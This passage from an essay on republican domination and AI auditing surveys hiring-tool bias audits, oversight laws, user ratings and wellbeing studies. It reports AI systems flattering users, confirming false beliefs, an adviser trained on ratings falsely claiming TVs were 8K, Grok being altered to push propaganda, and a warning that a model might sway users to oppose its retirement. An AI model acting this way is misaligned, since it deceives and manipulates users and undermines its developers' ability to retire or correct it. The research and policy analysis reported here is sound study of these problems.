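These sums also depend on knowing p. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the records of thousands of similar houses, but a new AI system has no such record. Lazar describes three obstacles to understanding these systems, which also make the risk harder to estimate. Companies keep important details secret, the systems have too many parts for one person to follow, and the models learn patterns that even experts can't interpret. Developers who trained models only to predict text found that the models could also play chess, translate and use other software. A new ability like these can give the owner a way to interfere that no earlier estimate of p included.

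An owner's aims can also change. A company may be sold, replace its chief executive, run short of money or come under pressure from a government. Its past behaviour is evidence about the people who were in charge then. An owner who planned to exploit users later would have good reason to treat them well until they depended on the product.

Suppose Office A has had five years without an override. Even if p had been as high as 45%, the chance of such a record would have been about 1 in 20. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the record whether p is above or below 1 in 100, the threshold used to judge whether the panel was worth its budget. Even this calculation assumes that p stayed the same for five years and will not change.

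The other numbers in the expected-loss calculation are easier to find than p. The evaluator can learn from Office A's rules which benefits the director could stop and that no one could reverse the decision. The evaluator can also test how well Office B's appeals work by putting sample cases through them. With those facts, the evaluator needs to know only that p is above zero to rank Office B above Office A. So uncertainty about p gives even a committed welfarist a reason to measure power directly. Kramer, whom Carter and Shnayderman quote on this point, thinks the best way to make the oppressive use of power less likely is usually to stop people from accumulating it.

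This is a weaker reason than a republican's, because it would disappear if someone could show that p was zero and would stay zero. Measuring power also doesn't settle how much to spend on constraining it. An evaluator with £200,000 and several unchecked officials would still have to guess which was most likely to turn hostile.

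## Outcome-based audits

Several laws now require audits of AI systems, so an evaluator may not have to collect the facts about an organisation's power from scratch. How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor has to examine, and some auditors look only at results.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

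The auditor normally starts with records of past applicants, which show each person's sex and race or ethnicity and whether the tool selected them. For each group, the auditor works out the selection rate, meaning the share of applicants who moved forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

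*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1. The auditor calculates the same ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio just satisfies this rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

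Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, which can be misleading. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but everyone in the top tenth is a man. The women's impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviewed only the top tenth would interview no women.

The employer has to publish the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. For each group, it must publish the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. It must also publish the number of people whose group the auditor didn't know.

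Suppose two retailers both publish a ratio of 0.8 for women. At one, the hiring director can change the tool's cut-off, replace the tool or overrule its choices at will. At the other, an agreement with the staff union fixes the cut-off, lets the director overrule the tool only for listed reasons, and gives rejected applicants an appeal. If neither director has ever overruled the tool, the two retailers' tables can be identical, just as the welfare scores of the two benefit offices were.

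The table can fail to show even a power that someone is using. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. If the audit covers only the tool, a director could reject every woman the tool selected, and the published ratio would still be 0.8.

Applicants have little control over this. The employer must tell them how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the city doesn't require the employer to offer one. The complaints page on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* site invites reports of missing audits, summaries and notices, but doesn't mention unfair rejections.

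One retailer among hundreds has little power over anyone's working life. The director's discretion becomes more serious when applicants have few other places to apply.

### How well the law has worked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it covers their software. For a republican, that discretion is a defect, since an employer who wants to avoid an audit can often decide that the law doesn't apply.

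Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The ratios were often hard to interpret because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure was 28% under the assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others.

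An auditor who has too few real records may use test data. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, whereas the city had found one in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

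The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but auditors would still have to count the same things.

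### What outcome audits can find

Outcome audits are still a good way to find abuse that is already happening, which an inspection of the rules can easily miss. For example, a company may have an excellent appeals procedure on paper while its software rejects qualified Black applicants, none of whom knows enough to appeal.

An audit that combines results across jobs can miss disparities within individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that 156 employers screened with software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a model then either recommended them for the job or did not. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When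 the paper examined each job separately, as American guidelines require, it found a statistically significant gap and a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions it could assess.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The first job's model selects 60 white and 40 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.67. The second job's model selects 50 white and 60 Black applicants. Together, the models select 110 white and 100 Black applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.91. Local Law 144 allows auditors to pool data from different jobs and employers, so the ratios published under it can hide disparities in the same way.

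Repeated audits can also catch erratic treatment. If an auditor put the same thousand applications through a tool every month and the results kept changing, someone would presumably be altering the tool, and the auditor could ask who and why. Bommasani and colleagues could rerun applicants through pymetrics' models because the same inputs always gave the same outputs. The audits in New York are much less suitable for detecting such changes. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report for only 13 users of these tools. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between the two, and some companies had replaced the old report with the new one.

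Erratic results suggest that someone can change the system at will, but steady results, like Office A's five years without an override, don't rule this out.

### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

People often complain that algorithms treat them arbitrarily, but they don't always use the word in the republican sense. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider whether "arbitrary" means unpredictable, unconstrained by any rule, or unreasonable. They mostly set aside "unconstrained" because an algorithm follows rules by definition. They settle on a version of "unreasonable" on which a decision is arbitrary if the decision-maker used a method poorly suited to its own aims.

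Creel and Hellman give the example of a model whose training data happen to include a few graduates of Williams College, all of them terrible employees. The model learns to reject Williams graduates, although this doesn't help the employer. Creel and Hellman don't think that a single employer who uses such a model wrongs the people it rejects. A rejected applicant would have to argue that the employer owes it to them to pursue its own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would.

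Republicans use "arbitrary" to describe a power, regardless of how good the decisions are. Suppose an employer uses an extremely accurate model but can alter it at will. The employer's power over applicants is arbitrary in the republican sense, even though the model's decisions are not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's. If instead a fixed rule bound the employer to the flawed model and a tribunal could overturn any rejection, the employer's power would no longer be unchecked, but the model's bias against Williams graduates would still be arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense.

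For the same reason, a republican should not accept that algorithms are constrained just because they follow rules, since those rules don't bind the person who chooses the software or decides when to ignore it. Creel and Hellman come close to this point when they say that, if an employer uses an algorithm only in some cases, we should count the human who decides when to use it as part of the selection procedure.

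Creel and Hellman worry that if many employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, a person wrongly rejected by one employer will be rejected by the others too. They think that exclusion from so many opportunities needs a justification, and that an arbitrary model can't provide one. A good impact ratio doesn't rule out this kind of exclusion, because a model can select equal shares of every group and still reject the same individuals every time.

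Bommasani and colleagues found evidence of this. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, the models rejected 4% for all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if each rejection were independent and equally likely, only about 1 person in 6,000 would be rejected ten times. That comparison is rough, since some jobs are harder to get than others, but their own analysis also found more total rejection than chance would produce. They then simulated everyone applying for every job. Each applicant would have had a recommendation from at least one model, but applicants would have had to send about 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

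Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision. If one model overlooked a qualified applicant called Alice and another overlooked Juan, neither would be shut out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reports that Creel has since argued that excluded people could reasonably reject a system with a single model if there were a feasible alternative that imposed little burden and didn't simply move the exclusion onto someone else.

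Random selection would help Alice and Juan, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce domination. If one vendor supplied all the models, it could still shut them both out of the market by changing every model at once. Creel and Hellman also suggest preventing one company or its algorithms from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending, which would do more to limit that power. Systemic exclusion and domination can also occur separately. If no one knows about the flaw that keeps rejecting Alice, then on Pettit's account no one is using it to dominate her. And a vendor that could knowingly shut people out of a whole profession has great power over them even if it has never rejected anyone unfairly.

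### When the system changes after the test

In 2025, several incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI showed how quickly a test result can go out of date. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok has a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that its operator can rewrite without retraining the model.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter checks and started publishing Grok's prompts.

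In June, Musk complained publicly that Grok was repeating the legacy media and said he was working on it. In July, Grok received instructions not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and it soon began praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said the faulty instructions had been in use for 16 hours.

An auditor who tested Grok on 13 May could have correctly reported that it answered questions about baseball without mentioning South Africa. The report would have been out of date the next day, even though the underlying model had not changed. More frequent tests would detect such a change sooner, but 16 hours is long enough to reach a great many people.

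The auditor could have learned something more lasting by asking who could edit the prompt, whose approval they needed, and whether anyone outside the company could reverse an edit. The May incident showed that one person could get around xAI's review. Stricter review would make that harder and protect users from rogue employees, but not from the owner, who can also change the review process. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice some changes but not stop them.

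### Audits that look beyond outcomes

Some newer laws and agreements require auditors or the organisations themselves to examine how decisions are made and supervised. They differ in how much they reveal about who can change a system and who can stop that person:

| | Status | Who can change the system? | Who can stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City's Local Law 144** | Enforced since July 2023 | Not covered | Not covered |
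| **EU Digital Services Act** | In force, with yearly audits | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| **EU AI Act impact assessments** | Originally due in August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Barely covered | Partly covered |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| **White House accord** | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

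The Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to matters such as fundamental rights and elections every year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An independent auditor then checks whether the platform has met its duties. To do that properly, the auditor has to find out how the company decides on changes to its algorithms, though the Act doesn't require a list of everyone who could make those changes.

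The Act also gives some outsiders the power to intervene. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included the misleading design of its blue check marks. Users get a little control as well, because the largest platforms have to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. The company can't lawfully withdraw this option, as it could a "Not Interested" button. An auditor who confirms that the option exists has found a limit on the platform's power, whether or not anyone uses it.

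Under the EU's AI Act, some organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk AI system. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A retailer with a hiring tool would normally be exempt. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom this could harm, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how anyone can complain.

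Those questions would have helped with the two benefit offices, because Office A would have had to describe its complaints procedure, and a reader might have noticed that no one could reverse the director's decisions. But Office A could have answered the question by writing that complaints go to the director. The organisation assesses itself and doesn't have to show that any overseer is independent of the person whose decisions they review.

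Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, governs itself internally, and manages the risks of using its own models in-house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the developer is complying. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of any documents it published with redactions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must then publish a high-level summary of the audit, and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

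An audit of a developer's internal controls covers more of what a republican would want to know than an audit under Local Law 144 does. The auditor may learn who has to approve a new model and whether a single executive can overrule the safety staff. But the audit is about catastrophic risk. A developer that quietly changed its chatbot's political advice might interfere with millions of people's choices without risking a catastrophe, and the auditor would have no reason to look into it.

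The developer also writes the framework and updates it every year, so it has a lot of control over the rules the auditor holds it to. Lovett would probably still count enforced written rules as progress, while Pettit would ask who controls them. The people affected have some control through the legislature that passed the law and the state attorney general who enforces it, but they can't sue under the law themselves, and people outside Illinois have no vote there.

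The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require an auditor to check who can rewrite a chatbot's instructions overnight and whether anyone can overrule that person. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company could later dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

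## User satisfaction and approval ratings

New York's rules don't require auditors to ask job applicants what they think of the software that screened them, but companies that make chatbots routinely ask their users for feedback. A user can usually click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer, and developers also pay people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these ratings to judge a chatbot and to train its next version.

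### How ratings train a chatbot

Comparisons are easier to combine than marks out of five, because people who use the scale differently can still agree about which answer is better. Developers use the comparisons to train a *preference model*, a separate AI model that gives each answer a score, r, for how much people would like it. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

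P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%. The developer adjusts the preference model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of answer that score well.

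The score depends only on the conversation, so it contains no information about who can change the chatbot or whose permission they need.

Ratings let users influence what a chatbot does later but don't give them control over it, because the developer decides whose ratings to collect, how much weight to give them and whether to use them at all. For example, OpenAI chose to add a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its model GPT-4o. In April 2025 it chose to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users too much, and later said that the new signal had probably contributed to the problem.

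### Approval and the loss of autonomy

The largest study of what users approve of is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgments by pressing them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or the person could ask it to draft a public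 comment and then submit the draft even though it doesn't express their view.

A transcript seldom shows what users really value or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a generous test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a rating of "severe".

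Severe cases were rare. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's own summary of the research:

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Distorted value judgments** | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Distorted actions** | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

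Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. If a chatbot behaved as Claude did and had similar users, about 76,000 of every 100 million conversations a day would have a severe potential to distort beliefs.

A few conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In about 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes to have ended a relationship or confronted a supposed conspirator because of it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no such cases for value judgments. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following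 a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

A separate dataset contains more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In this dataset, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across subjects.

Approval fell below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, and many of these users had expressed regret. But approval stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them; one typical remark was "you've opened my eyes". So people seem to give a chatbot lower ratings for a loss of autonomy if they notice it.

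#### Does training reward it?

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would pass users' taste for these conversations on to a chatbot. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for example by ending with a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one.

For each of these prompts, they collected 32 answers from Claude and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring one from a group of N. Increasing N roughly imitates stronger training. If the preference model scored disempowering answers higher, their share among the selected answers should have risen with N, but it hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this model to rate helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. It did not reward disempowerment as strongly as the thumbs data would suggest, but it did little to discourage it.

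The test's prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason. The thumbs data probably overrepresent very good and very bad conversations, because users choose which ones to rate. Users also rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. All the data come from one company's chatbot, and the researchers could not track users across conversations.

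Some of the approval also has a more innocent explanation. A user who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good draft has reason to be pleased, and an interaction can have potential for disempowerment without harming the user.

#### What this has to do with domination

Sharma and colleagues measure what happens to users, not the power that anyone has over them. They say that someone can be empowered within a very restricted situation, and one of their examples is a prisoner. A prisoner who understands their position and acts on their own values as far as the prison allows is not situationally disempowered. By the same definition, the slave of a kindly master need not be situationally disempowered, while a hermit over whom nobody has any power could be, because he could still hold many false beliefs.

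The thumbs data are therefore direct evidence that approval can miss a loss of autonomy, but only indirect evidence about domination. These users were losing autonomy in a conversation they had just read, and many of them still clicked thumbs-up. If Pettit is right that people can be dominated without knowing it, ratings should be even worse at detecting a power that its holder has never used, because such a power leaves nothing in the conversation for users to dislike.

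A few users talked as if they were dominated, calling Claude "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play. A republican would not conclude that Claude was their master, because a chatbot has little power over someone who can close the browser window. Anthropic has more power over users because it can change or withdraw the chatbot, but an evaluator can't learn about that power from how users address Claude.

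### Flattery

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case.

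Users may not notice flattery because it often sounds neutral. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People whose chatbot endorsed them were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot disapproved. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across the experiments, many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or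 "fair". An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported similar results from two experiments with 1,604 people.

The comparison with humans depends on which humans one chooses. Strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than friends. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to their critic Shaoshuai Meng, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Meng had called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, according to Simanaitis Says (2026), so the two sides don't seem to disagree about the cause.

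The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from people resenting the chatbot that disapproved of them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that its advice was the most useful. In a separate three-week trial, people rated conversations with the flattering chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral one, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives.

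Republican writers usually describe the weak flattering the strong, as a slave flatters an owner. A chatbot's flattery might therefore suggest that its users are in charge, and as a group they do have some influence because the company needs customers. But flattery also makes individual users trust the chatbot more and return to it more often, so the company's rating and its users' dependence on it can rise together.

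### Asking again later

A rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction, since the user hasn't yet tried the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how training on such ratings can go wrong. They trained a small language model to advise shoppers simulated by a larger model. The adviser could see a table of each product's price and features, but the shoppers had to ask the adviser about them.

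A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. A shopper who bought something suitable scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, someone who paid £500 when a suitable television was available for £400 scored 0.8. As training continued, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while their average score fell, eventually to below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. In one case the adviser told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the models on offer had that resolution, when neither did.

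In the experiment, nobody intended the adviser to lie about televisions, so the lie is better described as an accident of training. But a company that noticed its adviser lying and did nothing would be interfering with its customers' choices, in Pettit's sense, and earning better ratings for it.

Liang and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. An adviser trained this way said truthfully that none of the televisions was 8K, and satisfaction and real scores rose together. Both also improved in tests with human participants.

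There is less evidence on how ratings change outside the laboratory. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

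The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence. The researchers tested five qualities, including accuracy and clarity, and only trust passed the usual threshold of 0.05. With five tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck alone is roughly one in five. The evidence is also limited because most of the conversations were about homework.

Later ratings should help an evaluator find interference that has already happened, because by then people have had a chance to discover that the television isn't 8K. They are less useful for detecting power that nobody has used, such as the director's override in Office A.

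### Adaptive preferences and paternalism

People may report that they are content even when they know about a power over them. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, gives the classic explanation: people can form *adaptive preferences*, which have adjusted to fit limited options. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster meant an adjustment that people don't notice, unlike that of a monk who deliberately learns to want less. He suggested that we can be more confident that a want is really someone's own if they were free to do the opposite.

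Sen used the same idea to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be pleased with very little. One of his examples is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India.

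Most of the popularity of flattering chatbots doesn't fit Elster's description. The 500 people who tried three chatbots could choose any of them, and most preferred the flattering one. They may have chosen unwisely, but they weren't making the best of limited options. Elster's idea fits better when users have no choice. Suppose an employer replaces the office chatbot every few months without consulting anyone. Staff who used to mind may gradually stop caring which one they get, and their satisfaction ratings would improve even though the employer had as much power as before.

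Discounting what people say about their own satisfaction can be disrespectful. The philosopher Uma Narayan made this objection in 2002 in discussing women in a Muslim community in Delhi who veiled and lived in seclusion. She argued that outsiders were wrong to see them as dupes of patriarchy, since many of them clearly understood what they were giving up and had their own reasons for accepting it. Likewise, someone who clicks thumbs-up may know that a chatbot is flattering them and want comfort after a bad day. Sharma and colleagues allow that their ratings data may reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't regard all deference as disempowering.

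This objection is strongest against a developer who wants to change a chatbot for its users' own good. Sharma and colleagues recommend preference models that take users' empowerment into account. A chatbot trained that way might respond to someone who wanted a break-up message by asking what they valued in the relationship. The user might be better off, but the company would have decided this for them, and users would have no more control over the chatbot than they had when it flattered them. Republicans do not count a master's kindness as a check on his power, so they have no reason to count a developer's good intentions as one.

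The objection is much weaker against an evaluator who only reports that a power exists. Reporting that a company can rewrite its chatbot at will does not imply that satisfied users are mistaken about being satisfied. The objection is harder to answer when the evaluator wants to limit the company's power and the users would rather be left alone, like the benefit claimants who would give up their appeals panel for £200.

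### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Many of them were furious. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 13% mentioned relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Another complained that OpenAI had taken away a basic right to choose whom they talked to.

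The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how most users felt. But the people who wrote them would presumably have given GPT-4o excellent ratings on 5 August. Those ratings would have been sincere, yet OpenAI could still have removed the model the next day without asking anyone. The users' satisfaction made this power more serious, because someone who had built a business or a daily routine around GPT-4o could lose far more than someone who hardly cared which model they used.

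It is less clear whether this was domination. A café that stops selling a popular cake doesn't dominate its customers, and OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in the first place. Most users could switch to another chatbot with some inconvenience, so a republican should probably treat their complaint as minor. The case for domination is stronger for people who depended on the model for their livelihood or as their main source of emotional support, if nothing else could replace it. Access to one particular chatbot is not a basic liberty in Pettit's sense, though the ability to earn a living may depend on it.

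Within days of the protest, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints and restored GPT-4o as a legacy option. Users had influenced the decision, but they couldn't have forced it, and OpenAI kept the power to remove the model again. In early 2026 it announced that in February it would end access to GPT-4o through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the announcement and the renewed protests.

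OpenAI may have had good reasons for retiring the model. The same paper reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond well to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If that happened here, the product itself partly caused the protests, and a company that gave in to them would be basing the product's future on its appeal. A republican can accept all of this and still object that OpenAI alone decided what to do about it. Lai quotes one protester who compared the company to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

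Many users wanted more than the return of one model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts roughly 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. Some concern practical matters, such as notice periods and how quickly a company should retire a model. Others concern users' right to choose and limits on a provider's power to change its models. An enforceable notice period would have given the owner of that creative business time to prepare, whatever OpenAI thought of GPT-4o, but users could not ask for one with a thumbs-up button.

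## Wellbeing measures and the psychological effects of domination

Unlike thumbs-up clicks, wellbeing measures can detect harm that a satisfied user never connects with the chatbot. They might also detect domination, if being in someone's power makes people anxious or unhappy. Whether they do depends on what evaluators measure and how reliably domination has these effects.

### What evaluators measure

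In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published one of the first standards on AI and wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, explain in *IEEE 7010* how an organisation would use it. The organisation first identifies the people its AI system might affect and asks them about likely benefits and harms. A company selling school software, for example, would talk to pupils, teachers and parents. The organisation then chooses indicators from twelve domains: affect (people's moods and feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. It collects data before and after people start using the system, compares them with data from similar people, improves the system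 and repeats the process.

The standard is voluntary, and the organisation picks the indicators. Human rights come under the government domain, so an evaluator could include people's power to challenge decisions. But the director of Office A, the benefit office where no one can reverse an override, could choose health, income and life satisfaction instead. Office A would then look the same as Office B. Claimants can speak in the interviews, but this gives them no power to stop anything.

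OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied a chatbot's effects on its users directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants agreed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). Four scales measured loneliness (eight questions), contact with friends and relatives (six), emotional dependence on the chatbot (five) and excessive use (eleven).

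On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, may have caused both changes. Voice users ended up a little less dependent than text users, though heavy use tended to cancel the advantages of voice.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day also ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. The differences were small. One standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with an increase of 0.03 on the loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, and 0.10 on the dependence scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

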